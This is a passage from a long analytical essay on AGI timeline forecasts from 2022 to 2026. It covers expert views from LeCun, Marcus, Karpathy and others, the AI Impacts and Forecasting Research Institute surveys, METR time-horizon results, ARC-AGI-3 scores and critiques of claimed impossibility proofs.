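|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | transformative AI | median about 2050 (2020) | median 2040 (2022) |
| Geoffrey Hinton | machines smarter than people | 30 to 50 years or more | 5 to 20 years (2023) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | automated coder | median late 2029 | median mid-2028 (2026) |

These changes are not three independent pieces of evidence, because all three people were watching the same systems improve, and forecasters who use METR's chart will tend to revise their forecasts together when it changes. Hinton gave reasons why machines might overtake people, but no calculation to support his estimate of 5 to 20 years. His change of mind deserves attention mainly because he knew the technology well and had expected a long wait. He had also just left Google, so he had less to gain from predicting an early date than the leaders of AI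 companies do.

AI companies give some of the earliest dates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2024 that "powerful AI", more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. OpenAI has a more specific target of March 2028 for an AI researcher that can advance deep learning, and says it is making strong progress towards it. Such a system wouldn't necessarily match people at other kinds of work, so this is not a date for AGI under most definitions.

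A near date helps both companies raise money. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest earlier pace, plausibly caused by AI. The company also had a reason to say it had not yet reached the threshold, because it had planned to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. In August it said its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already reached the threshold.

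## Why some experts still expect decades or more, 2022 to 2026

Most experts who expect a longer wait accept that AI has improved quickly but doubt that the improvement will continue all the way to human-level AI. Some think today's methods lack something essential. Others expect money, power or data to run short, or think tests make AI look better than it is at real work. A few claim to have proved that trying to build human-level AI is hopeless.

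### What today's methods may lack

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He thinks scaling language models won't lead to human-level AI. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed building machines around a "world model", which predicts the results of actions the machine might take. A person knows that a glass will fall if she pushes it off a table, so she doesn't have to try it. A machine with a good world model could likewise compare plans before acting, and learn a new skill from a few attempts. LeCun wants machines to learn such models largely from video.

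He often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second, the child has received 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 bytes, or about 10^14. That is roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. But bytes are a poor measure of how much a learner gains. Much of what the eyes send is repetitive, while text is a summary of what people found worth recording. Children born blind also grow up with normal intelligence, although they still have touch and hearing.

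In a report by the AAAI (2025), researchers writing about embodied AI raised a related worry. Writers leave out everyday knowledge they assume readers share, so a machine can't get all of it from text. A machine that only watches may learn which things occur together, but not how to act. Yet they didn't conclude that the wait would be long. They thought the field might already have some or even most of the building blocks for a machine with human-level performance across many tasks, and they saw no intrinsic obstacle to building one.

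Gary Marcus, the psychologist who in 2017 expected a wait of 20 to 50 years, is more concerned about reliability. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training examples but can fail badly on unusual ones. He wants researchers to combine them with symbolic methods, in which programs apply explicit rules to explicit facts. In the same year he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI in 2029 would not be able to do three of these five things:

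- watch a film and say accurately what is going on
- read a novel and answer questions about it reliably
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The coding and proof tasks now look like the weakest part of his bet, because recent progress has been fastest in programming and mathematics. Cooking still looks hard because it requires a robot. The title of his essay has aged badly, because language models improved a great deal after 2022.

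Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said AI agents couldn't yet learn continuously on the job or use a computer well enough to replace an employee. He also expected reliability to improve slowly, because he had found at Tesla that each additional "nine", such as going from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, took about as much work as the one before. He had taken a nearly perfect ride in a self-driving car in about 2014, and more than ten years later companies were still extending self-driving service city by city.

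Small differences in reliability matter a lot in long jobs. Suppose a job has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job 12% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9%, 98% of the time. LeCun has made a similar argument about language models, whose errors he expects to multiply with every word they write. But the calculation assumes that the system never corrects its mistakes. Systems that test their own code do correct mistakes, which is partly why they can now finish software tasks that take people many hours.

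Many researchers share the doubt about scaling. The AAAI's 2025 report includes a survey of 475 people, 67% of them from universities and 53% from North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. In the survey, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Only 19% of the sample worked for companies, as van der Weij pointed out in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, so people with first-hand knowledge of the largest models were probably a small minority.

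The 76% may also come from fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, and 36% answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If about a third answered the question on scaling, then about 120 of 160 people doubted that scaling would be enough.

More importantly, the question did not include a date. Researchers who think AGI needs a new idea should answer "unlikely" whether they expect it in 2032 or 2300. Companies also keep changing their methods while they scale, so current approaches could fail without causing a long delay. LeCun himself said in October 2024 that human-level AI might be about ten years away, although he thought it needed a different design.

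### A test with unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how well AI systems handle situations they haven't met before. The test consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games, but the best AI score at release was 0.50%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under the conditions the foundation uses to compare different companies' models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

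Those conditions depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With the foundation's Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which let it use OpenAI's own features for preserving its hidden reasoning between moves and condensing long histories.

Astra scored above 96% at every reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter, but as low as 17.5% with the Standard harness. The same model played the same games, so much of the difference probably came from how well it kept track of what it had worked out. This fits the view that memory is a weak point of current systems, but it also suggests that engineers can work around the weakness, at least within a single game. The foundation still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

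Astra also learned quickly. The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions taken by those who completed each level. Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the foundation's Greg Kamradt described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". However, that result came from the Provider Adapter, not the harness on which Astra scored 62.7%.

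These results count against the stronger claims about what language models can't do. Astra wrote compact notes on where objects were, how they behaved and which moves to make in what order. In a third set-up, where it could also run its own code, it played a maze game with guards. It wrote one program to find a route, another for the combat rules and a third to predict the guards' patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened. This is a world model in LeCun's sense, though of a very simple world. Astra produced its notes and programs without researchers adding a separate symbolic system, though Marcus could point out that the notes and programs were themselves symbolic.

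Weaker versions of the same claims are still defensible. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, while a cook has to deal with slippery pans and customers who change their minds. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and says that the games lack the complexity of the real world. The test also doesn't measure whether a system would learn from months in a job, as Karpathy wants, or learn about physical objects from video, as LeCun wants. Some of the games are public, so companies may have trained their models on similar ones, although ARC Prize didn't publish the games used for these scores.

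Astra was also expensive. Its run with the Standard harness cost $26,098. The foundation paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus per game completed, so the same money would have paid for about 2,000 attempts before bonuses. A system that expensive might match people at such games and still not meet the surveys' requirement that it be cheaper than people.

The change was so fast that a forecaster who took the 0.50% figure in March as a sign that AI was decades from handling unfamiliar games would have been badly wrong within six months. But quick success on one kind of problem doesn't show how many other kinds remain unsolved.

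### Money, power and data

Even if scaling could produce human-level AI, companies might not be able to keep scaling. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written essays on AI and computing power, expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027.

Part of his argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. A model may write thousands of words in one attempt and learn only whether the final answer was right, so it gains much less information from the same amount of computation than when it learns to predict every word of a text. Companies could ignore this inefficiency while reinforcement learning used little of their training computation. Using ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total by only 9% if it starts at 1% of training computation, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if it starts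 at half.

Some of the fast progress since 2024 may therefore have come from an increase that companies can't cheaply repeat. They can also improve results by letting a model work longer on each question, but then each use costs them more.

Power, chips and data set further limits. In 2024 Epoch AI judged that companies could keep increasing the size of their largest training runs at the existing pace until 2030, with power and chips as the most likely obstacles. It also expected that, sometime between 2026 and 2032, models would have used all the available public text written by people. In programming and mathematics, companies can replace some of that text with problems whose answers a computer can check. They have no equally good replacement when training models to manage staff or judge an essay.

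Better algorithms could make up for some of the lost growth in computation. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic. But researchers need computers to test new algorithms, so a shortage would slow that work too.

A slowdown of this kind could easily delay human-level AI by years. As an illustration, suppose AI systems had a time horizon of 16 hours in May 2026 and the horizon doubled every four months until January 2027. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would then take five more doublings:

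| Doubling time from January 2027 | Year-long tasks at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 4 months | September 2028 |
| 1 year | January 2032 |
| 2 years | January 2037 |
| 5 years | January 2052 |

Even if each doubling took 15 times as long as before, AI would reach year-long software tasks in decades, not centuries. Such tasks are still well short of human-level AI, so the full wait would be longer. Limited inputs alone would stretch it to centuries only if progress almost stopped and better algorithms no longer compensated.

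### Tests and real work

AI might also have further to go than its scores suggest. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) collected evidence against several well-known tests. One was SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix real faults in open-source software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this test in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model often failed and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, so they had probably seen those solutions in training.

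Remembered solutions make a model look better than it is, while some of the flawed problems make it look worse by rejecting correct answers. Landgrebe and Smith also compared the test with SWE-bench Pro, whose creators used private code that models were unlikely to have seen. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro at its release, while comparable models scored above 70% on the older test. As Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, the new tasks were also longer and harder, so nobody can say how much of the gap came from memorised answers.

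In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam used evidence closer to real work. He read the results on OpenAI's own research tasks as flat, at a time when benchmark scores were rising quickly. OpenAI's November figures make that reading hard to maintain, because its agents' success rates on tasks of a few hours had at least doubled since March. But the agents still failed on most of these tasks, so the evidence supports Naam better on how capable they were than on how fast they were improving.

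The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI's effects will come slowly because of the gap between test performance and real work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they pointed out that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, so a model can pass the exam without being able to do the job. They also treated inventing a method, building useful products and adopting them as separate steps. Like Horvitz, they compare AI to electricity, which took factories about 40 years to use to full benefit, and they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too.

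This forecast is more about use than ability. In the surveys, AI researchers estimated when machines could do the work, whether or not anybody adopted them, so slow adoption doesn't by itself delay HLMI. But it could delay HLMI indirectly, because much of what a nurse or a site manager knows isn't written down, and AI systems may have to do such jobs to learn them. If hospitals won't let a system practise until it is reliable, and it can't become reliable without practice, adoption and ability will both grow slowly. This problem affects AI research less, because AI companies can use their own systems without permission from a hospital or a regulator.

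### A claimed proof that learning a mind is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious argument for a long wait. They claim to have proved that machine learning cannot produce human-like AI in any realistic amount of time. They infer that a system built within "the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

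Their proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect error-free examples from a distribution *D*, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and has a fixed amount of memory for the finished program. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that thinking is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves like a person does exist, but it is difficult to find.

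They set a very low standard for success. Let *s* be a situation, described by a string of *n* ones and zeros. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *B_s* the ones a person might show in situation *s*. A program *A* is good enough if

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B_s*] ≥ |*B_s*| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The fraction is the chance of success by guessing, and *ε*(*n*) is the required improvement, which can shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If there are two possible behaviours and only one is human-like in each situation, guessing succeeds 50% of the time. With *n* at 100 and *ε*(*n*) equal to 1/*n*, the program then has to succeed 51% of the time. Ingenia's method needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

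The proof works by contradiction:

- It starts from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to say which.
- Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is NP-hard. Computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that the time needed to solve NP-hard problems grows explosively with their size in the worst case.
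- Now suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method. Somebody could give it the puzzle's strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", and test the resulting program on new strings.
- If the program did better than guessing, a perfect program would exist, and if not, it wouldn't. That would solve the puzzle quickly, so Ingenia can't have a fast method.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the last two steps of the proof. Ingenia's method has to learn from human behaviour, but the labels in the puzzle can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. A method that does well on human behaviour might still fail on the puzzle, and then there is no contradiction. The proof does show that no fast method can learn every such pattern, but computer scientists already knew that some patterns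 are practically impossible to learn.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary, and a learning method can use its regularities. When people play chess, for example, their moves are nearly always legal and usually have a purpose. Guerzhoy showed the problem with the proof by replacing "human behaviour" in it with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, something neural networks have done since 2012.

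Guerzhoy doubted that the proof could be repaired by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results no machine could learn to predict. People can hold little in memory and usually need pen and paper, and if the data include what they write down, the learning problem may become much easier. He argued only that van Rooij and colleagues hadn't shown that a machine can't learn human behaviour, and didn't claim to have shown that one can.

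His objection looks decisive against the proof as it stands. The theorem also doesn't by itself support a timeline of "decades". NP-hardness describes how the worst cases get harder as they grow, and estimating a date would also require knowing how large and how typical the real cases are. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard too, yet in 2006 researchers found an exact solution for a case with 85,900 stops.

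Van Rooij and colleagues anticipated that some readers would find today's AI impressive, and replied that such systems seem human-like only in casual tests, while careful tests reveal large differences. That is often true, but AGI as most people define it has to match what people can achieve, not how they behave. Their point about inevitability is better. A company that calls AGI inevitable is claiming that its method is bound to succeed, and no company has shown that.

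### The claim that AGI is impossible

Landgrebe and Smith think AGI is impossible, "not merely distant or difficult", because nobody can make an adequate mathematical model of the human mind or of the world in which people act. A computer can only run a model, so faster computers wouldn't help.

Their main technical idea is non-ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average gain is 5% a round, so 100 rounds would turn $100 into about $13,000 on average, but a few enormous winners account for that average. A typical player, who wins half the rounds, loses about 5% a round and ends up with about 50 cents.

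Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so the past is not a fair sample of the future. Machine learning is guaranteed to perform well only when new data come from the same distribution as the training data. They say this condition never holds in an open world.

But a machine could succeed without a guarantee. People also have to learn from a limited past and act in a future that differs from it, and they manage well enough. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they can't argue that people manage this because the mind is partly non-physical. They argue instead that engineers can't obtain the right model. Simulating a brain exactly would require the state of about 10^26 particles, which nobody could measure.

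That is a good argument against copying a brain particle by particle but a weak one against AGI, because a machine can do a task well without a model of the person who normally does it. Language models, for example, were built without simulating a speaker's brain, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that these models produce mostly correct syntax, although they add that the models miss some of its fundamental principles.

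### Who still says centuries?

The people most often quoted as sceptics now disagree with one another by far more than some of them disagree with the AI companies.

| Expert | Most recent dated view | Year given |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | about ten years away, with a new design | 2024 |
| Andrej Karpathy | about a decade away | 2025 |
| Gary Marcus | bet against AGI by 2029 | 2022 |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | not in the next few decades | 2024 |
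| Robin Hanson | median about 2150 | undated |
| Rodney Brooks | 2200 | 2018 |
| Landgrebe and Smith | never | 2026 |

No prominent expert appears to have published a new forecast since 2022 that puts human-level AI several centuries away. Hanson comes closest, with a median of about 125 years from now. Brooks gave his date of 2200 before language models became widely used. In his yearly scorecards of his own predictions, he says only that a robot won't understand people as a six-year-old does until after 2050. Van Rooij and colleagues gave a minimum wait, which is consistent with arrival in either 2080 or 2800.

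LeCun and Karpathy think that current AI lacks important parts, but both expect researchers to find them in about ten years, roughly the time Moravec once allowed for computers to become a thousand times faster. Anthropic and OpenAI expect human-level AI in about two years.

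## How surveyed opinion moved, 2022 to 2026

Researchers as a group expect human-level AI much later than the AI companies do, but their timelines have shortened quickly. In the summer of 2022, machine learning researchers gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, would exist by 2060. By December 2024, that date had moved up to 2042. In spring 2026, a panel of experts forecast a different kind of AGI, and their answers imply a 50% chance by around 2057.

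### The same questions in 2022, 2023 and 2024

AI Impacts, which helped run the 2016 survey, has repeated it three times with nearly the same questions. The first repeat, described in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), ran from June to August 2022 and again went to authors from two machine learning conferences. The second, described in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), ran in October 2023 and drew on six conferences and journals.

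The newest round dates from December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

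The table shows the year by which each group estimated a 50% chance of HLMI and of full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation.

| Answers collected | People | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

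In the first six years, the HLMI date became one year earlier and the date for full automation became 26 years later. In the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the two dates became 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively. The most obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those months. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, had been out for two years by the 2022 survey, so respondents may have reacted more to products they could try than to published research.

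Respondents appear to have shortened the whole forecast by roughly the same proportion between 2022 and 2023. In 2022 the group expected to wait 7 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 38 years for a 50% chance, and 142 years for a 50% chance of full automation. In 2023 those waits were 4, 24 and 93 years, which is 35% to 43% shorter. Grace and colleagues report that the year for a 10% chance of HLMI moved only from 2029 to 2027, but that date was already close and couldn't come much closer.

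The 10% figure is a probability, but Computerworld's *AI pros are increasingly uneasy about the technology* reported it as a share of people in the statement that "10% fear machines could surpass human capability in all tasks within three years". A group's average can be 10% because everyone sees a one in ten chance, or because a tenth of its members are certain and the rest rule it out. The 2023 group also gave a 90% chance of no such machine by 2027, so its forecast won't have failed if none exists by then.

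### The gap between tasks and jobs

The gap between the two dates was 104 years in 2022 and 56 years in 2024. This could suggest that the framing effect is wearing off. But both waits have been getting shorter, and the gap shrinks with them even if respondents are as inconsistent as before. Comparing the waits with each other avoids this problem:

| Survey | Wait for HLMI | Wait for full automation | Ratio |
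|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 years | 122 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 38 years | 142 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 24 years | 93 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 18 years | 74 years | 4.1 |

By this measure the inconsistency has grown slightly in every round. According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey's researchers still don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and phrasing may contribute.

Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2037. Chris McComb of Carnegie Mellon University told Computerworld that he thought this "extremely" unlikely. He said AI often struggles in novel situations, and when his team put people and AI systems to work together, the people turned unfamiliar problems into ones the AI could handle. This reason to expect the last jobs to be hard to automate has since weakened, because GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games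 without instructions in 2026, but those games were much simpler than most workplaces.

Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute also doubted the 2037 date, but he was sure that AI could do the vast majority of present jobs by 2050. His example was a parcel that robots pack, drive, fly and deliver from a home in Bangalore to the door of a cabin on a remote lake in the Adirondacks. Someone who agrees with him could still choose 2098 or 2116 for full automation, which also covers the last few jobs. Those jobs don't explain why respondents expected HLMI much sooner, because HLMI covers them too.

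The 2023 group expected rapid progress on shorter pieces of work. It gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do 35 of 39 listed tasks within ten years, and even odds of building a payment processing site from scratch by 2028. However, it expected AI to take about nine decades to be able to do every occupation.

### How much of the change comes from who answered

A group's forecast can change without anyone changing their mind if different people answer. The post *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) gives this as a reason it tracks named individuals. The point applies to the jump between 2022 and 2023, because AI Impacts expanded its survey from two venues to six. But the 2024 round used the same six venues as in 2023, and its HLMI date was still five years earlier, so the added venues can't account for all of the movement.

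Response rates have also fallen, from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. One reader commenting on the 2023 results under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that many AI researchers don't worry about the dangers of AI and might not have opened the survey. The objection was mainly about the questions on risk, but it would also apply to the timeline estimates if unworried researchers expect human-level AI later. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, which makes bias by career or location less likely but is weaker evidence against bias by opinion.

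Another omission probably makes the dates too late. The researchers said when reporting the 2024 results that people at the leading AI companies were likely to be underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues that supplied the email addresses. If these employees expect HLMI sooner than academics do, as the heads of their companies say they do, including more of them would give an earlier date. It would also add more people with a financial interest in an early date.

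The results also depend on statistical method. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and combining people's answers requires judgement. For the 2022 round, Portfolio gives a date of 2059, while Grace and colleagues give 2060. That one-year difference doesn't matter here, but a five-year change between rounds deserves more caution than a 13-year one.

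### A panel that answers again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same panel repeatedly, which reduces the problem of changing samples. It asked the panel in summer 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

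The institute compared both sets of answers from 264 experts and superforecasters. The experts' mean forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's forecasts hardly changed. About 15% raised theirs by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by as much, and many of these changes cancelled each other out in the average. The panel's forecasts therefore moved much less over nine months of rapid progress than the AI Impacts survey results did over the 14 months after the summer of 2022, although the questions are too different for an exact comparison.

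In the 2026 round the institute also asked about AGI, here meaning a system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The experts' median year was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. They gave that assumption an 80% chance, which lowers their chance of AGI by 2039 from 25% to 20% and by 2050 from 50% to 40%, and moves their median to around 2057. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is 40% and their unconditional median is later than 2047.

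Multiplying medians can give a result that most of a panel would reject, because the 80% and the 50% may come from different people, as in this invented panel of three:

| Panellist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| Second | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| Third | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 28.5% |

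The product of the two medians is 40%, but two of the three panellists give AGI a chance of less than 29% by 2050. The mismatch arises because the panellist who most doubts that AGI will come also expects it soonest if it does. Multiplying the medians would be much safer if the biggest doubters also expected AGI latest. That pattern seems more likely on a real panel, but it can't be confirmed from the published medians.

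The panel's answers about AGI are hard to reconcile with its answers about AI's effects. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI would reach level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance that it would reach level 10, for a combined 35% chance of an effect at least as great as agriculture's. But the calculation above gives only a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Perhaps many experts think AI could transform society that much without meeting the institute's demanding definition of AGI. The 35% is also an average, which a few very confident people can raise, whereas the 20% comes from medians.

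Answers to an earlier question can also be misread, because panellists were predicting what the panel would later say about the pace of progress, not giving their own probabilities. Someone who is certain that progress will be slow, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 25% even though her own probability of rapid progress is zero. According to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, critics noticed the confusion and the institute revised its report. For the 2026 question about AGI, panellists instead estimate the chance that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Their answers are real probabilities, but still depend partly on how reluctant the panel will be to call anything AGI.

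### How the experts did on a recent forecast

The same round included a question about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate instead of 50%, and results bearing on the answer began to arrive before the survey closed. The longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours.

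On 8 May METR added the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year. The horizon had to grow by only another 10% to reach the experts' figure, with more than seven months to go. At one doubling every four months, that would take a little over two weeks.

The longer-range forecast looks even more cautious. The median expert gave a 50% chance that an AI model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028, and the public said 2037. From the Mythos figure, eight hours is less than one and a half doublings away:

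| Doubling time | 80% horizon reaches eight hours |
|---|---|
| 4 months | October 2026 |
| 7 months | February 2027 |
| 3 years | June 2030 |

The experts' two answers imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 requires a doubling about every seven months, while reaching 8 hours in 2030 requires one only about every two and a half to three years after that. They may have had good reasons to expect this, such as limits on computing power. But if they picked 2030 because it sounded reasonable, without working out the growth it implied, they probably underestimated progress a great deal.

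This is good evidence that experts underestimated how fast AI would improve at software, but weaker evidence that their AGI dates are too late. One new model produced the whole jump, and METR has too few very long tasks to measure such models precisely. Some panellists will also have answered before 8 May. The AGI question covers law, medicine, management and every other non-physical occupation, where AI's horizon may be much shorter. Still, panellists who based their AGI date on slow progress in software now have a reason to bring it forward.

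Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers moved many of their forecasts for specific achievements substantially earlier, which suggests that AI had progressed faster than they expected. The 2016 forecasts had looked about right, or slightly too optimistic, when checked against the first five years. So experts haven't always been too cautious, but since 2022 they mostly have been. Even so, the panel's median expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI laboratories do, as Portfolio notes.

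### What answers from 2024 say about late 2026

The people who gave the 2042 date answered before any of the systems behind METR's recent results existed. They hadn't seen models complete software tasks that take people many hours, or the evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. AI Impacts didn't publish their answers until 21 months after they were given.

There have been too few survey rounds to establish a steady rate at which experts change their minds, so the surveyed date can't be reliably updated by extending the trend. In the 14 months from October 2023 to December 2024, the date moved five years earlier. At that pace, it would move another eight or nine years earlier by December 2026, to about 2033. At the pace between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, it would instead move 22 years earlier, to 2020, which has already passed.

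If researchers use their information well, nobody should be able to predict which way their next revision will go, because someone who already knows she will choose an earlier date next year has a reason to choose it now. Their revisions might still be predictable if they react to evidence too slowly. Their forecasts have moved 18 years in the same direction since 2022, which is some sign of that.

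Named forecasters, however, have reversed direction twice. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026*, the forecasters it follows moved towards earlier dates in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 they moved towards later ones, except for Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, who moved earlier. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. These are a few people with a strong interest in the subject, selected partly for their good records. But if ordinary researchers followed the same pattern, the 2042 date may have moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The most recent AI Impacts survey answers come from just before the 2025 reversal.

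A small poll from October 2026 gives much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews, a technology news site, conducted an online poll of 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks unlike those it was trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person.

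| When AGI arrives | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| it already exists | 22.3% |
| within two years | 24.3% |
| in three to five years | 19.4% |
| never | 3.9% |

Two-thirds of them therefore thought AGI was here or would be within five years. The poll is too small, and its definition too loose, to show that the field as a whole now agrees. Doing "a wide range" of tasks is much easier than doing every task, and the definition doesn't mention cost. Respondents may have overestimated AI in other answers too. For example, 26.2% said AI could already improve itself with little human help, although a month later OpenAI concluded that people remained central to its research.

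The poll suggests that people who doubt current methods don't always expect a long wait for AGI. Of the 103 respondents, 54 (52.4%) thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and 68 thought it was already here or would come within five years, so at least 19 must have given both answers. Some of them may have contradicted themselves by saying that AGI existed and still needed a breakthrough, but others probably expected the breakthrough to come soon. This is another reason not to assume that the 76% of AAAI survey respondents who doubted that scaling would yield AGI were forecasting a long delay.

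Opinion among AI safety researchers shifted again after METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that people in the community who had feared a rogue superintelligence in about a decade now feared one within the next few years. Some more sceptical observers had partly come to agree. But most people, even in the community, still thought the extreme dangers were probably years rather than months away.

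The magazine described the community as a small world and mentioned that Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, two of the people it quoted, are married to each other. Several alarmed statements from such a group are weaker evidence than the same number from people who reached their conclusions separately. The people quoted were also responding to a single, partly redacted report.

The concern extends beyond that circle, though. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Eric Horvitz and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic among its authors. Horvitz's co-authorship shows that he considers rapid self-improvement serious enough to study, which makes it hard to justify citing him to dismiss it as centuries away. It doesn't supply the date missing from his earlier work, because co-authoring a paper about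 a hypothetical is not a forecast.

### Do experts nearly agree on AGI by 2035?

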